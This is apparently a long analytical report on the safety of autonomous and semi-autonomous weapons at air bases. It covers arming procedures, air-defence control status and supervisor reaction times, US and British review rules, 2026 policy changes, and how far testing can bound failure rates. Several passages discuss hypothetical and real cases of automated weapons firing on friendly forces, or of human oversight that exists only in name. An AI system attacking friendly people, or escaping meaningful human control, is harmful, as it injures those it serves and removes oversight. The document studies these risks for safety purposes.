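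The crew must be sure which kind of missile it is loading. NATO forces generally paint training rounds blue and mark high explosive with a yellow band, so that a colleague can spot a mix-up from several metres away. Paint would not have prevented the accident on the Taiwanese corvette in 2016, because the crew knew that two of the missiles were live and connected them anyway.

Ground crews remove the last safety pins at a marked place near the runway, with the aircraft facing empty ground or an earth bank. If a rocket motor ignites there, the missile should hit nothing important. This works for a weapon that flies straight, but a missile that searches for a target after launch, or a loitering munition that can turn round, may come back towards the base whichever way it was facing.

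The pilot of a crewed jet usually keeps both hands in view while armourers work under the wings, so they can see that nobody is touching the switches. The operators of an uncrewed jet may be several kilometres away or on another continent, so the armourers have to rely on a voice in a headset. Carrying the firing key until they have finished gives them some of the certainty they would have with a crewed jet.

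Before take-off, the tower and the air defenders need the same information about the flight, including the return route as well as the outward one, because aircraft look most like attackers when they are coming home.

A commander who permits a semi-autonomous drone to engage approves a particular target or group of targets. For an autonomous weapon, the commander approves a zone, a period and a type of target, and so takes responsibility for a shot at something nobody has yet seen.

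Sometimes only a procedure separates a weapon that needs human approval to attack from one that does not. Tan gives the example of Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still had to approve or abort each attack. Such a rule is a real safeguard, but a force under pressure might be able to drop it by changing an order and a setting.

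On the way home, the operators switch the weapons to "safe" and report any unfired missiles. If a missile failed to leave its rail when commanded, they treat it as likely to fall or fire at any moment. The aircraft then takes a route that avoids buildings, lands, and stops in the arming area. It may taxi to its parking place only after armourers have replaced the pins.

Aircraft on alert for an attack skip much of this sequence because crews loaded them hours or days earlier. A commander who keeps ten drones on alert can launch each one perhaps an hour sooner, but has ten live weapons parked among people.

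### Who may shoot over the base

The sortie rules protect the base from its own drone, but the drone also needs protection from the base's guns and missiles. That protection depends largely on weapons control status.

An air defence commander sets the status, often for a whole region, and can set it separately for different weapons, heights or sectors. For example, the missile batteries might be on "tight" because friendly jets use the airspace they cover, while the guns beside the runway go to "hold" for ten minutes as a drone lands. American forces pair the status with a warning about the likelihood of attack: white for unlikely, yellow for probable and red for imminent or under way. Under "red" and "tight", crews should expect an attack but must still identify each target as hostile before firing. "Free" suits airspace with no friendly aircraft in it, so a base with a busy runway can seldom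 use it safely.

The status leaves a large exception for self-defence. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 relied on this exception because their screen showed a missile coming straight at them. A soldier can judge what counts as self-defence in the circumstances, but someone has to define it as a rule for an automatic gun. A rule to fire at anything whose path ends inside the base's fence would cover every aircraft on final approach. A narrower rule, such as firing only at small objects that fall steeply, would spare the aircraft but let low-flying drones through.

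The order also has to reach the weapon. If a commander changes the status from free to tight and nobody changes the setting on one gun, that gun will keep firing at unidentified aircraft. Crews therefore repeat the order back, and the gun's display should show the current status.

Airspace coordination reduces the number of unidentified aircraft. American and allied forces can declare a base defence zone around an air base, extending roughly as far as its short-range weapons can reach, with set procedures for entering, leaving and answering IFF. Planners publish these zones in an airspace order, along with routes, heights and times for the day's flights. A returning aircraft that follows its route at the right time gives the defenders evidence that it is friendly without relying on its transponder.

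This evidence is weaker when drones depart from their planned times or routes. A drone with a strong tailwind may arrive ten minutes early, and a damaged one may cut straight across the defended zone. Small quadcopters are even harder to schedule, because a platoon may launch one with a minute's warning. At a minimum, the base needs a single desk whose staff know about every friendly drone in the air and have a direct line to the gun crews. The American forces that shot down a border agency's drone in Texas in 2026 apparently lacked that knowledge.

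### What a supervisor can do in a few seconds

The target's speed is the first limit on how thoroughly a person can check a shot. In an invented example, a gun's radar forms a track at 3 km, and the gun must open fire by the time the target is 1 km away. The software needs two seconds to classify the track, and the supervisor needs five to notice the symbol and press a button.

| Target | Speed | Time to fly 2 km | Time left for checking |
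|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven drone | 50 m/s | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Jet-powered drone | 140 m/s | 14 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Fast missile | 300 m/s | 7 seconds | None |

With half a minute, the supervisor can call the drone desk and ask whether the object is friendly. With seven seconds, the supervisor can glance at a camera picture or a flight schedule if either is already on the screen. Against the missile, the supervisor can make useful decisions only beforehand, by choosing the gun's mode, the sectors it covers and the hours when it may fire by itself.

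When a supervisor has seven seconds to act, the effect of hesitating depends on whether the gun needs approval to fire. If it does, hesitation stops it from firing, and a real attacker may get through. If the supervisor has only a veto, the gun fires, possibly at a friend. The commander should choose the arrangement based on which mistake would be worse that day, and the supervisor has to know which one is in force. The director who readied the Patriot launchers before the loss of the American F/A-18 either did not know which arrangement was in force or had forgotten.

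*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. A base could routinely take its gun out of automatic mode whenever a friendly aircraft enters the approach route. Someone must then be responsible for switching it back, or the gun may still be out of automatic mode when an attack comes, as the one on USS Stark was.

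#### When supervision is only nominal

A person at a console may have almost no influence on the weapon. Their influence depends partly on training, and Hawley found that poorly trained Patriot crews left the system almost fully automatic in practice. Supervisors need to have seen the software make mistakes. During a drill, instructors can add a friendly aircraft shown as a missile, without warning, and then discuss what the supervisor did.

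People cannot watch a quiet screen well for long, so a base that defends itself day and night needs enough supervisors to keep shifts short. It also needs a rule that nobody leaves the console until a replacement has sat down. The number of weapons per supervisor matters too. If four jet-powered drones approach four guns at once, one supervisor with seven seconds can check only one track properly and has to leave the other three to the software.

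The stop control has to work even when other parts of the system have failed. A button on the same screen as the targeting software is useless if that software freezes, so a separate switch that cuts the firing circuit is safer. Even an instant stop can't recall rounds already fired. A Phalanx gun fires up to about 75 rounds a second, so if a supervisor takes one second to react, it has already fired dozens. A missile in flight can be stopped only if it can still receive a command.

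Supervisors also need the authority to use that control. On firing ranges, anyone of any rank who sees danger can usually call a ceasefire, while only a few people can give the order to start. A similar rule at a base would let a junior operator stop a gun without first persuading an officer. In the Gettysburg case, the ceasefire order came almost five minutes after a radio call to stop shooting, which suggests how much this matters. But a mistaken stop during a real attack could get people killed, and a supervisor who expects to be punished for one will hesitate to stop the gun. The force therefore has to accept some unnecessary stops and agree in advance how the crew restarts the gun.

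### Reviews before a weapon reaches the base

Senior officials should examine how a weapon might fail before a supervisor takes over at the console. The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which, according to CNAS, aims primarily to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Designers can reduce the consequences of a failure without making it less likely, for example by limiting how far and how long a weapon may search. The original 2012 text required a weapon to break off its attack, or ask an operator before continuing, if it could not finish within the time its commander intended.

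All American weapons go through testing and legal review. Autonomous ones also need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, unless they qualify for an exemption, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy defence secretary can waive this senior review if the military need is urgent.

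According to Breaking Defense, an American news site, the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide officials through them. It did not impose major new limits on what developers could build.

The exemption for supervised weapons that defend an installation covers many of the weapons around a base. It is reasonable because such weapons have a long record and an operator can stop them. But it assumes that the supervision is real, and a gun could avoid the senior review even if its operator lacks the time, training or authority to intervene.

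Concern about unintended engagements has kept at least one American weapon out of service. CNAS describes LOCAAS, a small munition that could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but defence leaders feared it would attack the wrong target, especially on longer or wider searches. A data link to an operator would have reduced that risk, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and given an enemy a link to attack.

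#### The joint weapons safety review

The senior review deals mainly with whether the force should have the weapon at all, while the joint weapons safety review checks that people can store, carry and use it without hurting themselves. Hall explains that the safety review applies to any munition or associated system, autonomous or not, that an American service could use in joint operations. This wide scope matters at a shared base, where an Army gun may stand next to Navy missiles and Air Force jets.

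The service that wants an autonomous weapon must first show that the risk is acceptable given the benefit, and officials check the planned use against policy and law. The developers then have to meet measurable safety requirements. Hall thinks three should be mandatory for autonomous weapons: protecting people, surviving an operation predictably and safely, and exchanging data reliably with other military systems. If the weapon misses a safety threshold, officials may withdraw their approval of the requirement, which can send the project back for changes.

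Hall, writing in 2017 as a member of the Joint Staff, thought the existing process would need only minor modification and expected genuine autonomy in weapons to remain rare. After several years of software updates, the weapon that reaches a base may be quite different from the one reviewers first assessed. The review is therefore most convincing for hazards that change slowly, such as the warhead, the motor and the way crews handle them.

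#### Does anyone have to be "in the loop"?

Officials often answer worries about autonomous weapons by saying that a person is always involved. In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. CNAS, however, says the directive sets up a process for senior leaders to approve or reject new uses of autonomy, but doesn't require a person to approve each attack or to watch it and be able to stop it.

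CNAS reads the directive more accurately. The directive provides a way to approve weapons that attack without further action by an operator. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan notes that this phrase has no agreed definition and that the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible. The Pentagon's statement may describe current practice for newer AI weapons, but a base commander cannot infer from it that someone will be watching a particular gun.

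### British rules and the Geneva talks

A British defence policy of June 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean a person supervises the weapon in real time or sets its limits beforehand. Like the American policy, it has no fixed rule about who must fire the weapon, and in practice its requirement is close to the American one for appropriate judgment.

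The British government has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Yet the Royal Navy has long used Phalanx, which can fire automatically, and British troops used the land version to protect their base at Basra in Iraq. The government's statement was consistent with this use partly because British doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's broader intent, which Phalanx cannot do. Under the American definition, Phalanx in automatic mode is a supervised autonomous weapon, so a comparison of the two countries' promises has to start with their definitions.

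The safety reviews differ more. A British project team has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the weapon's risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable in its intended use. If an extra barrier would cost little, the team has to justify leaving it out. American reviewers also weigh and accept risks, but their standards rely more on set categories and numerical limits, such as those for fuzes. A safety case is easier to adapt to an unusual site than a fixed limit, but harder for an outsider to check. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires Britain to review the legality of new weapons. The United States has not joined that treaty and does its reviews as a matter of national policy.

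No international agreement specific to autonomous weapons fills the gaps between national rules. In September 2026, governments in Geneva revised a draft framework under a United Nations weapons convention. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, relaying The Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations got several safeguards removed from the draft. One would have required weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and another would have required people to review targets that AI identifies. The draft still calls for human control and judgment, but it is not binding.

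### What changed in 2026

#### The missing directive

President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a new review every year because AI is changing quickly. It argues that earlier administrations slowed the military's use of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and that rivals were developing autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight.

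The deadline passed on 3 September. IANS reports that the Pentagon had not released a revised directive by late September, and no new text appears to have become public since. The Pentagon may have a revised version that it has not published. For now, outsiders can only use the 2023 version to judge a weapon.

The memorandum loosens some rules, but it also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. It instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer therefore could not quietly install an update that changes how a base's gun starts, but it would also need the government's agreement to switch off a faulty gun remotely.

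The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate draft that would regulate autonomous weapons and military AI, and a shorter House version that would have the Pentagon update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. It was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate text.

#### New targeting doctrine

In April the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how American forces choose targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine says that a person initiates actions in current systems. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

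The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. An appendix adds that automation cannot replace human thinking and that commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement is hard to reconcile with the use of automatic guns such as Phalanx, unless the official did not count their older, hand-written software as AI.

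The doctrine covers how forces plan attacks, so it does not change the settings on a gun beside a runway. It matters for bases because more of the weapons stored there may be designed for a person to monitor attacks rather than start them. The base's own guns have worked that way for decades, and Patriot's history suggests that the change would require more training and staff. Bloomberg's account mentions no new training standard, and it notes that the doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

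#### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September affected bases more directly. ExecutiveGov reports that a service may not repeat a safety review for the same counter-drone system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Approvers must also accept test results and safety measures that another service or agency has cleared. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. Where tests suggest low or manageable risk, approvers are to let units use a weapon under temporary or conditional approval before the paperwork is finished.

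Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Hegseth issued a corrected version of the guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The corrections she describes concern which lawyers handle the reviews, so the limit on repeated safety reviews probably still stands.

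The case for speed is strong at a base that has no working defence. Such a base cannot respond if a drone comes, and the deaths at Port Shuaiba show how serious that can be. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Hegseth argued that military procedures were not keeping up with changes in warfare. A second service that repeats the first one's tests on an identical weapon may also learn nothing new.

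Sharing reviews could even improve them. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will store technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all these reviews. If the Army discovers that a launcher reacts badly to a certain radar, the Air Force should then learn of the problem before buying the launcher.

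A weapon's hazards depend partly on where it is placed. Suppose reviewers clear a small interceptor to protect an airfield in the desert. Staff at a second airfield want it for the same purpose, but there the interceptors would fly over a fuel store and cross the route of a hospital helicopter. Because the weapon and its use are the same, an official might decide that there has been no material change. It is unclear from the public accounts whether a new site can count as one, or who decides.

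The paperwork also gives officials who are unsure a reason to approve. A refusal requires a signed explanation and a report to the task force, while the accounts include no similar requirement for approving a weapon for an unsuitable site.

This example uses invented numbers to show when a local check is worth the wait. Suppose a full review takes 60 days, and the base faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of an attack that the new weapon would stop. Waiting then carries about a 6 per cent chance of a preventable attack. Suppose also that one site in 50 has a serious local hazard, which would cause an accident one time in four. Skipping the review then carries a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident. If an attack and an accident would do equal harm, the base should not wait for the full review.

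A base far from any war might face an attack on only one day in 100,000. Waiting 60 days for a review would carry a 0.06 per cent chance of a preventable attack, and the review would be worth the delay. This low-risk case matters because the memorandum covers bases inside the United States, where many of the fears are about surveillance, according to Vincent.

A shorter check could suit both bases. If specialists can find most local hazards in a two-day visit, the delay at the threatened base carries a 0.2 per cent chance of a preventable attack, less than the accident risk the visit would mostly remove. They could walk the lines of fire, list what is behind them, measure nearby radar emissions and compare the gun's sectors with the flight routes. The review of the weapon itself takes longest, but the services could reuse it and repeat only the local check at each site.

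Temporary approvals become permanent if no one follows up on them. A GAO report of 14 October 2026 gives some reason to doubt that anyone will. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although the department's guidelines encourage such monitoring.

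Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the report does not single out counter-drone weapons. The staff shortage is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026, and the auditors reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

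## How large is the risk, and can testing measure it?

A commander who accepts an autonomous weapon at a base would like to know how often it will attack something friendly and how much damage it will do before someone stops it. Public sources do not seem to give either number for any autonomous weapon now in service.

### Why one fault could do more harm in an autonomous weapon

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the think tank CNAS, says the damage from an autonomous weapon could be very large. He sets law and ethics aside and assumes the weapon works properly under most conditions. He compares it with a semi-autonomous weapon that could have the same sensor and software, so the main difference is whether a person chooses each target.

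Scharre defines risk as the probability of a failure combined with its consequences. The consequences depend on damage potential, his term for the harm a weapon could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential increases with warhead size, ammunition supply, rate of fire, reach and the time people take to intervene. He illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars, supposing that the same fault makes each of them mistake friendly radars for enemy ones.

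| Weapon | Who picks the target | Time in the air | Likely harm from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, by firing at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong radar, if one is in the seeker's view |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | The munition | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong radar anywhere in a wide area |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | A person approves each shot | Many hours | One missile before the operator notices |
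| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

A person who approves each shot may well approve a wrong one at first, as the Patriot crew did with the British Tornado, but can refuse to repeat the mistake after learning what happened.

An autonomous weapon can therefore be more dangerous even if it makes fewer mistakes. In an invented example, a semi-autonomous drone attacks a friendly target on one sortie in 1,000, and its operator stops after one missile. A fully autonomous drone makes this mistake half as often but fires all six of its missiles. On average, over 1,000 sorties, the semi-autonomous drone hits one friendly target and the fully autonomous drone hits three.

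Scharre then considers a common-cause failure in many weapons that run the same software. In the worst outcome, which he calls "mass fratricide", large numbers of weapons attack their own side. He thinks people are much less likely to fail together, because different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions.

Suppose a force has 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of attacking a friendly target. If their faults are independent, one drone will fail about every ten days on average. If the only cause is a shared software fault, all 1,000 will fail on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. The average number of failures is the same, so multiplying probability by consequence gives the same risk in both cases. But with independent faults, the force can investigate the first accident and ground the other drones.

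There seems to be no public case of many autonomous weapons turning on their own side together. One of Scharre's real examples comes close, though it involved crewed aircraft. Eight American F-22 fighters were crossing the international date line on their first Pacific deployment when all their onboard computer systems shut down. Testers had missed the fault, although the date line was well known. Scharre's source is a retired general's remark on television, which gives few details. If the account is right, one software fault disabled several aircraft at once but didn't make them attack anyone.

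Both the F-22 and Patriot ran conventional software. For machine learning, Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition programs identified meaningless patterns as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The experiment shows that such programs can make mistakes people would not expect, but not how often such patterns would appear in front of a camera at a base.

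The danger of mass fratricide is smaller with fixed guns than with aircraft. Scharre points out that crews of existing supervised weapons are close enough to disable them physically. A gun at the fence also has a short range. Uncrewed jets can fly much farther, and ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the U.S. Air Force wants a fleet of 1,000. The full argument about mass fratricide would apply to these semi-autonomous jets only if their software could choose targets.

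### Does the wider process catch mistakes?

CNA (2018), a report by a non-profit research organisation separate from CNAS, argues that people control the use of force long before a weapon fires. Planners decide where to place the weapon, commanders set its rules and instructors train its crew. CNA calls these steps, together with testing and policy, a safety net. If one step fails, the others may still catch the mistake. For example, CNA argues that corridors for returning aircraft might have helped prevent Patriot from shooting down the American F/A-18.

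CNA's best evidence comes from Afghanistan, where mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces. From 2009, the international force there began planning operations around what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, and placed snipers beforehand so that troops would have less need for artillery and bombs. Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent harm to the missions. Soldiers still decided when to fire, but made fewer decisions in a hurry.

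Humans made these decisions, so the improvement is not direct evidence about autonomous weapons. CNA also describes a case in which the safety net worked badly. In Afghanistan, the rate of incidents that harmed civilians was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft, although the drones had good cameras and precise weapons. CNA blames complicated command arrangements, poor information sharing, and the drones' apparent precision, which made forces complacent, so they used inadequate procedures. An autonomous weapon with a reputation for accuracy could have the same effect on a base's staff.

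A second CNA report, *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), found that the common concerns about military AI carry a low real risk of outcomes such as friendly fire. Lewis examined four concerns: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell military targets from civilians. A software fault shared by a whole fleet was not one of the four, so his finding does not contradict Scharre's argument.

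Lewis also takes some risks seriously, including attacks on friendly forces. He warns that an autonomous weapon may communicate too little for others to correct a misunderstanding, and may have no operator to override it. He complains that public debate concentrates on the wrong dangers. He compares this to the oil company BP requiring employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking, three years before its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

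One safeguard has weakened since 2018. Lewis saw the slow pace of American procurement as partly protective. A programme took 91 months on average from the first analysis of needs to the first available system. By 2026 the Pentagon was trying to shorten approvals for counter-drone weapons and speed up software development.

### People also repeat their mistakes

People often shoot at their own side too. According to CNA, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the major fighting in Iraq in 2003, or 17 per cent. This figure is not comparable with Patriot's similar rate in the same war, because it is a share of casualties and Patriot's is a share of engagements. Neither figure measures how often a person or a machine fires on friendly forces when it has the chance.

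People can also repeat an error many times before anyone stops them. On 23 March 2003 a company of U.S. Marines crossed a bridge at Nasiriyah in Iraq. Another company, which was pinned down and didn't know this, called for air support. The pilots of the A-10 attack aircraft that responded were told that no friendly forces were north of the bridge. In CNA's account, the aircraft made at least eight attacks over about 20 minutes and killed at least ten Marines. When the survivors tried to retreat, the other company told the pilots not to let them back across the bridge.

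Scharre compares a person who approves each shot to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. At Nasiriyah people approved every attack, but their approval didn't help because they all relied on the same false report. Shared orders and training can also lead people to make the same mistake, as when Patriot crews learned to trust their system. Scharre is still probably right that a thousand people are less likely to fail in the same minute than a thousand copies of a program. CNA's examples show that a human error can last for 20 minutes, but each involved only a few units.

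### Are some accidents inevitable?

Scharre expects occasional failures whatever precautions a force takes. He bases this on normal-accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed largely from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

At Three Mile Island, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open. Its indicator light failed too. All this happened in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

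Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually when a system's parts interact in too many ways for anyone to foresee and one failure leads to the next before people can intervene. He called the second condition tight coupling. A base's air defences can meet both conditions, because a gun may depend on several radars, IFF equipment and a data network, and its crew may have only seconds to notice that one of them is wrong.

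Supporters of high-reliability theory are more hopeful. They study organisations that operate dangerous systems with few accidents, and find well-trained people who constantly look for signs of failure and learn from near misses. Researchers often cite the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, which have become much safer since the Forrestal fire.

Scharre's example is SUBSAFE, a programme of checks on the design, materials, construction and testing of American submarines. The Navy introduced it in 1963 after losing the USS Thresher. An admiral told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, but only one since. That submarine, the USS Scorpion, was lost in 1968 and had not been certified under SUBSAFE. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the 40 years to 2003. The difference is very unlikely to be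 due to luck, though improvements in submarine technology may explain some of it.

Both theories could be right, because very rare accidents still happen. Normal-accident theory does not predict an accident rate, which also makes it hard to disprove. If a system has had no accident, a supporter can always say that not enough time has passed.

The disagreement matters most when a force decides what to spend money on. A believer in high reliability would invest in training, inspections and reporting. If Perrow's theory is right, another safeguard may also add complexity, so it may be better to limit the harm a failure can do. For example, a base could keep fewer drones live at once or load each with less ammunition.

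Scharre doubts that many armed forces could copy SUBSAFE for all their autonomous weapons. Armed forces have had serious lapses even in handling nuclear weapons. In 2007 an American B-52 crew unknowingly flew six nuclear weapons between two bases. The weapons stayed on the aircraft, unsecured, until someone found them the next day.

None of these cases involved machine learning. High-reliability methods depend on finding out why small errors happen, which is harder when nobody can trace an error to a particular line of code.

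### Three million clean trials

If a weapon passes friendly vehicles in repeated trials and never attacks one, testers can use the number of trials to calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

If the weapon fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound, testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

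(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a weapon has a probability p of failing in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, so pn is about 3 and the limit is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

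| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 8 years |

The American limit on the probability of a fuze arming before launch is one in a million, so that is a natural target for a whole weapon. If the weapon fails once during the tests, the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target.

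The true failure rate may be much lower than this upper bound. It could also be slightly higher, because a weapon that fails on average once in a million trials would still have a 1 in 20 chance of passing all three million.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, running one scenario a million times provides no more evidence than running it once. Similarly, flying 1,000 identical drones on the same day tests only once for a fault that depends on the date.

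If the weapons have a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces each time they meet them, three million encounters in a campaign would lead to about 300 such attacks. Scharre warns that officials might consider that rate quite safe.

Organisations that lack enough trials often rely on judgement. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably closer. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the estimate of 1 in 100,000 by testing alone.

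### What simulation, component tests and analysis add

A simulator can run three million trials much faster than a test range, and it can include situations too dangerous to stage with real people. Its results apply to the real weapon only if the simulated world behaves like the real one in relevant ways. If the simulator's programmers had not thought of the date line, no number of runs would have revealed the F-22's fault. Engineers can compare a simulator's predictions with a smaller set of real trials, but those trials will mostly cover ordinary conditions.

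Testing components separately can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a weapon can harm friendly forces only if two safeguards fail together. Engineers test each safeguard 3,000 times without a failure, so each probably fails less than once in 1,000 times. If the safeguards are independent, both should fail together less than about once in a million times. Showing this takes 6,000 component trials instead of three million trials of the whole weapon.

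Testing the safeguards separately reduces the number of trials needed only if they fail independently. If a shared fault defeats both safeguards once in 100,000 times, the combined failure rate could be about 11 times as high as the engineers think. They would have at most a 6 per cent chance of seeing that fault in 6,000 trials. In the earlier fault-tree example, a bad update was a shared fault of this kind and caused almost all the risk.

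Engineers can also study the design. For a small program, such as a zone check, they may be able to prove mathematically that it never permits a shot outside the mapped zone. But the proof assumes that the map and the weapon's position are correct, that the hardware works, and that they stated the rule correctly.

Large programs are much harder to analyse. Scharre cites estimates that ordinary commercial software has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing can reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the lower rates it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's code to zero, but that code had only about 500,000 lines and needed teams of engineers.

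A neural network is even harder to test, because its behaviour depends on numbers learned from examples. CNA expects traditional testing to be unsuited to systems that change and adapt over time. Lewis adds that a system in operation may have changed since it passed its tests. Developers can avoid this by freezing the network's numbers before testing and keeping them frozen in service, but they will have to test it again whenever they update it.

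### New software in the same aircraft

An aircraft's autonomy software can change quickly, even during a flight. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that the YFQ-44A, the prototype of Anduril's FQ-44 Fury, completed tests with one program, switched to another in the air, and then landed. The two programs were Hivemind, from the American company Shield AI, and Anduril's own Lattice.

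The Air Force wants such changes to be easy. Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) explains that a common government standard separates the mission software from the aircraft, so the Air Force can install new algorithms quickly, whichever company wrote them.

If Hivemind completed 30,000 clean trials on this aircraft, the results would provide almost no evidence about how often Lattice mistakes a friend for an enemy. Evidence about the airframe, the bomb racks and any purely mechanical locks would still apply. Testers would have to record which program was running at each moment, because "hours flown by the YFQ-44A" would combine two different systems.

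The switch between programs also needs testing. Suppose one program stores a no-fire zone in a format that the other cannot read. Each program might pass its own tests, but the aircraft could lose the zone during the switch. Testers would have to try the switch in both directions, with real mission files loaded.

Small updates can also gradually weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Suppose each monthly update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault unnoticed. After a year, there would be about a 1.2 per cent chance that the whole fleet had such a fault, which the 30,000 trials of the original version could not have detected.

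The 2012 version of the American directive on autonomous weapons required regression testing after a software change, in which engineers repeat earlier tests to check that the update has not broken something that used to work. Computers can do much of this overnight, but the old tests may not cover a new function. If each monthly version needed 30,000 new trials, testers would have to run about 1,000 a day.

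Earlier evidence also becomes weaker when the same software operates in new surroundings. Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A in February 2026, over the Mojave Desert (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). By September the aircraft had flown with crewed fighters (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions, and its software worked out how to manoeuvre and carry out simulated combat tasks. Hivemind has since flown several uncrewed jets together and practised attacking aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

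It makes sense to test in easier conditions before harder ones, but a safe flight over a desert is weak evidence that the software can tell friends from enemies in a mixed formation. Safe formation flights are also weak evidence of how it would behave in a crowded parking area with weapons loaded.

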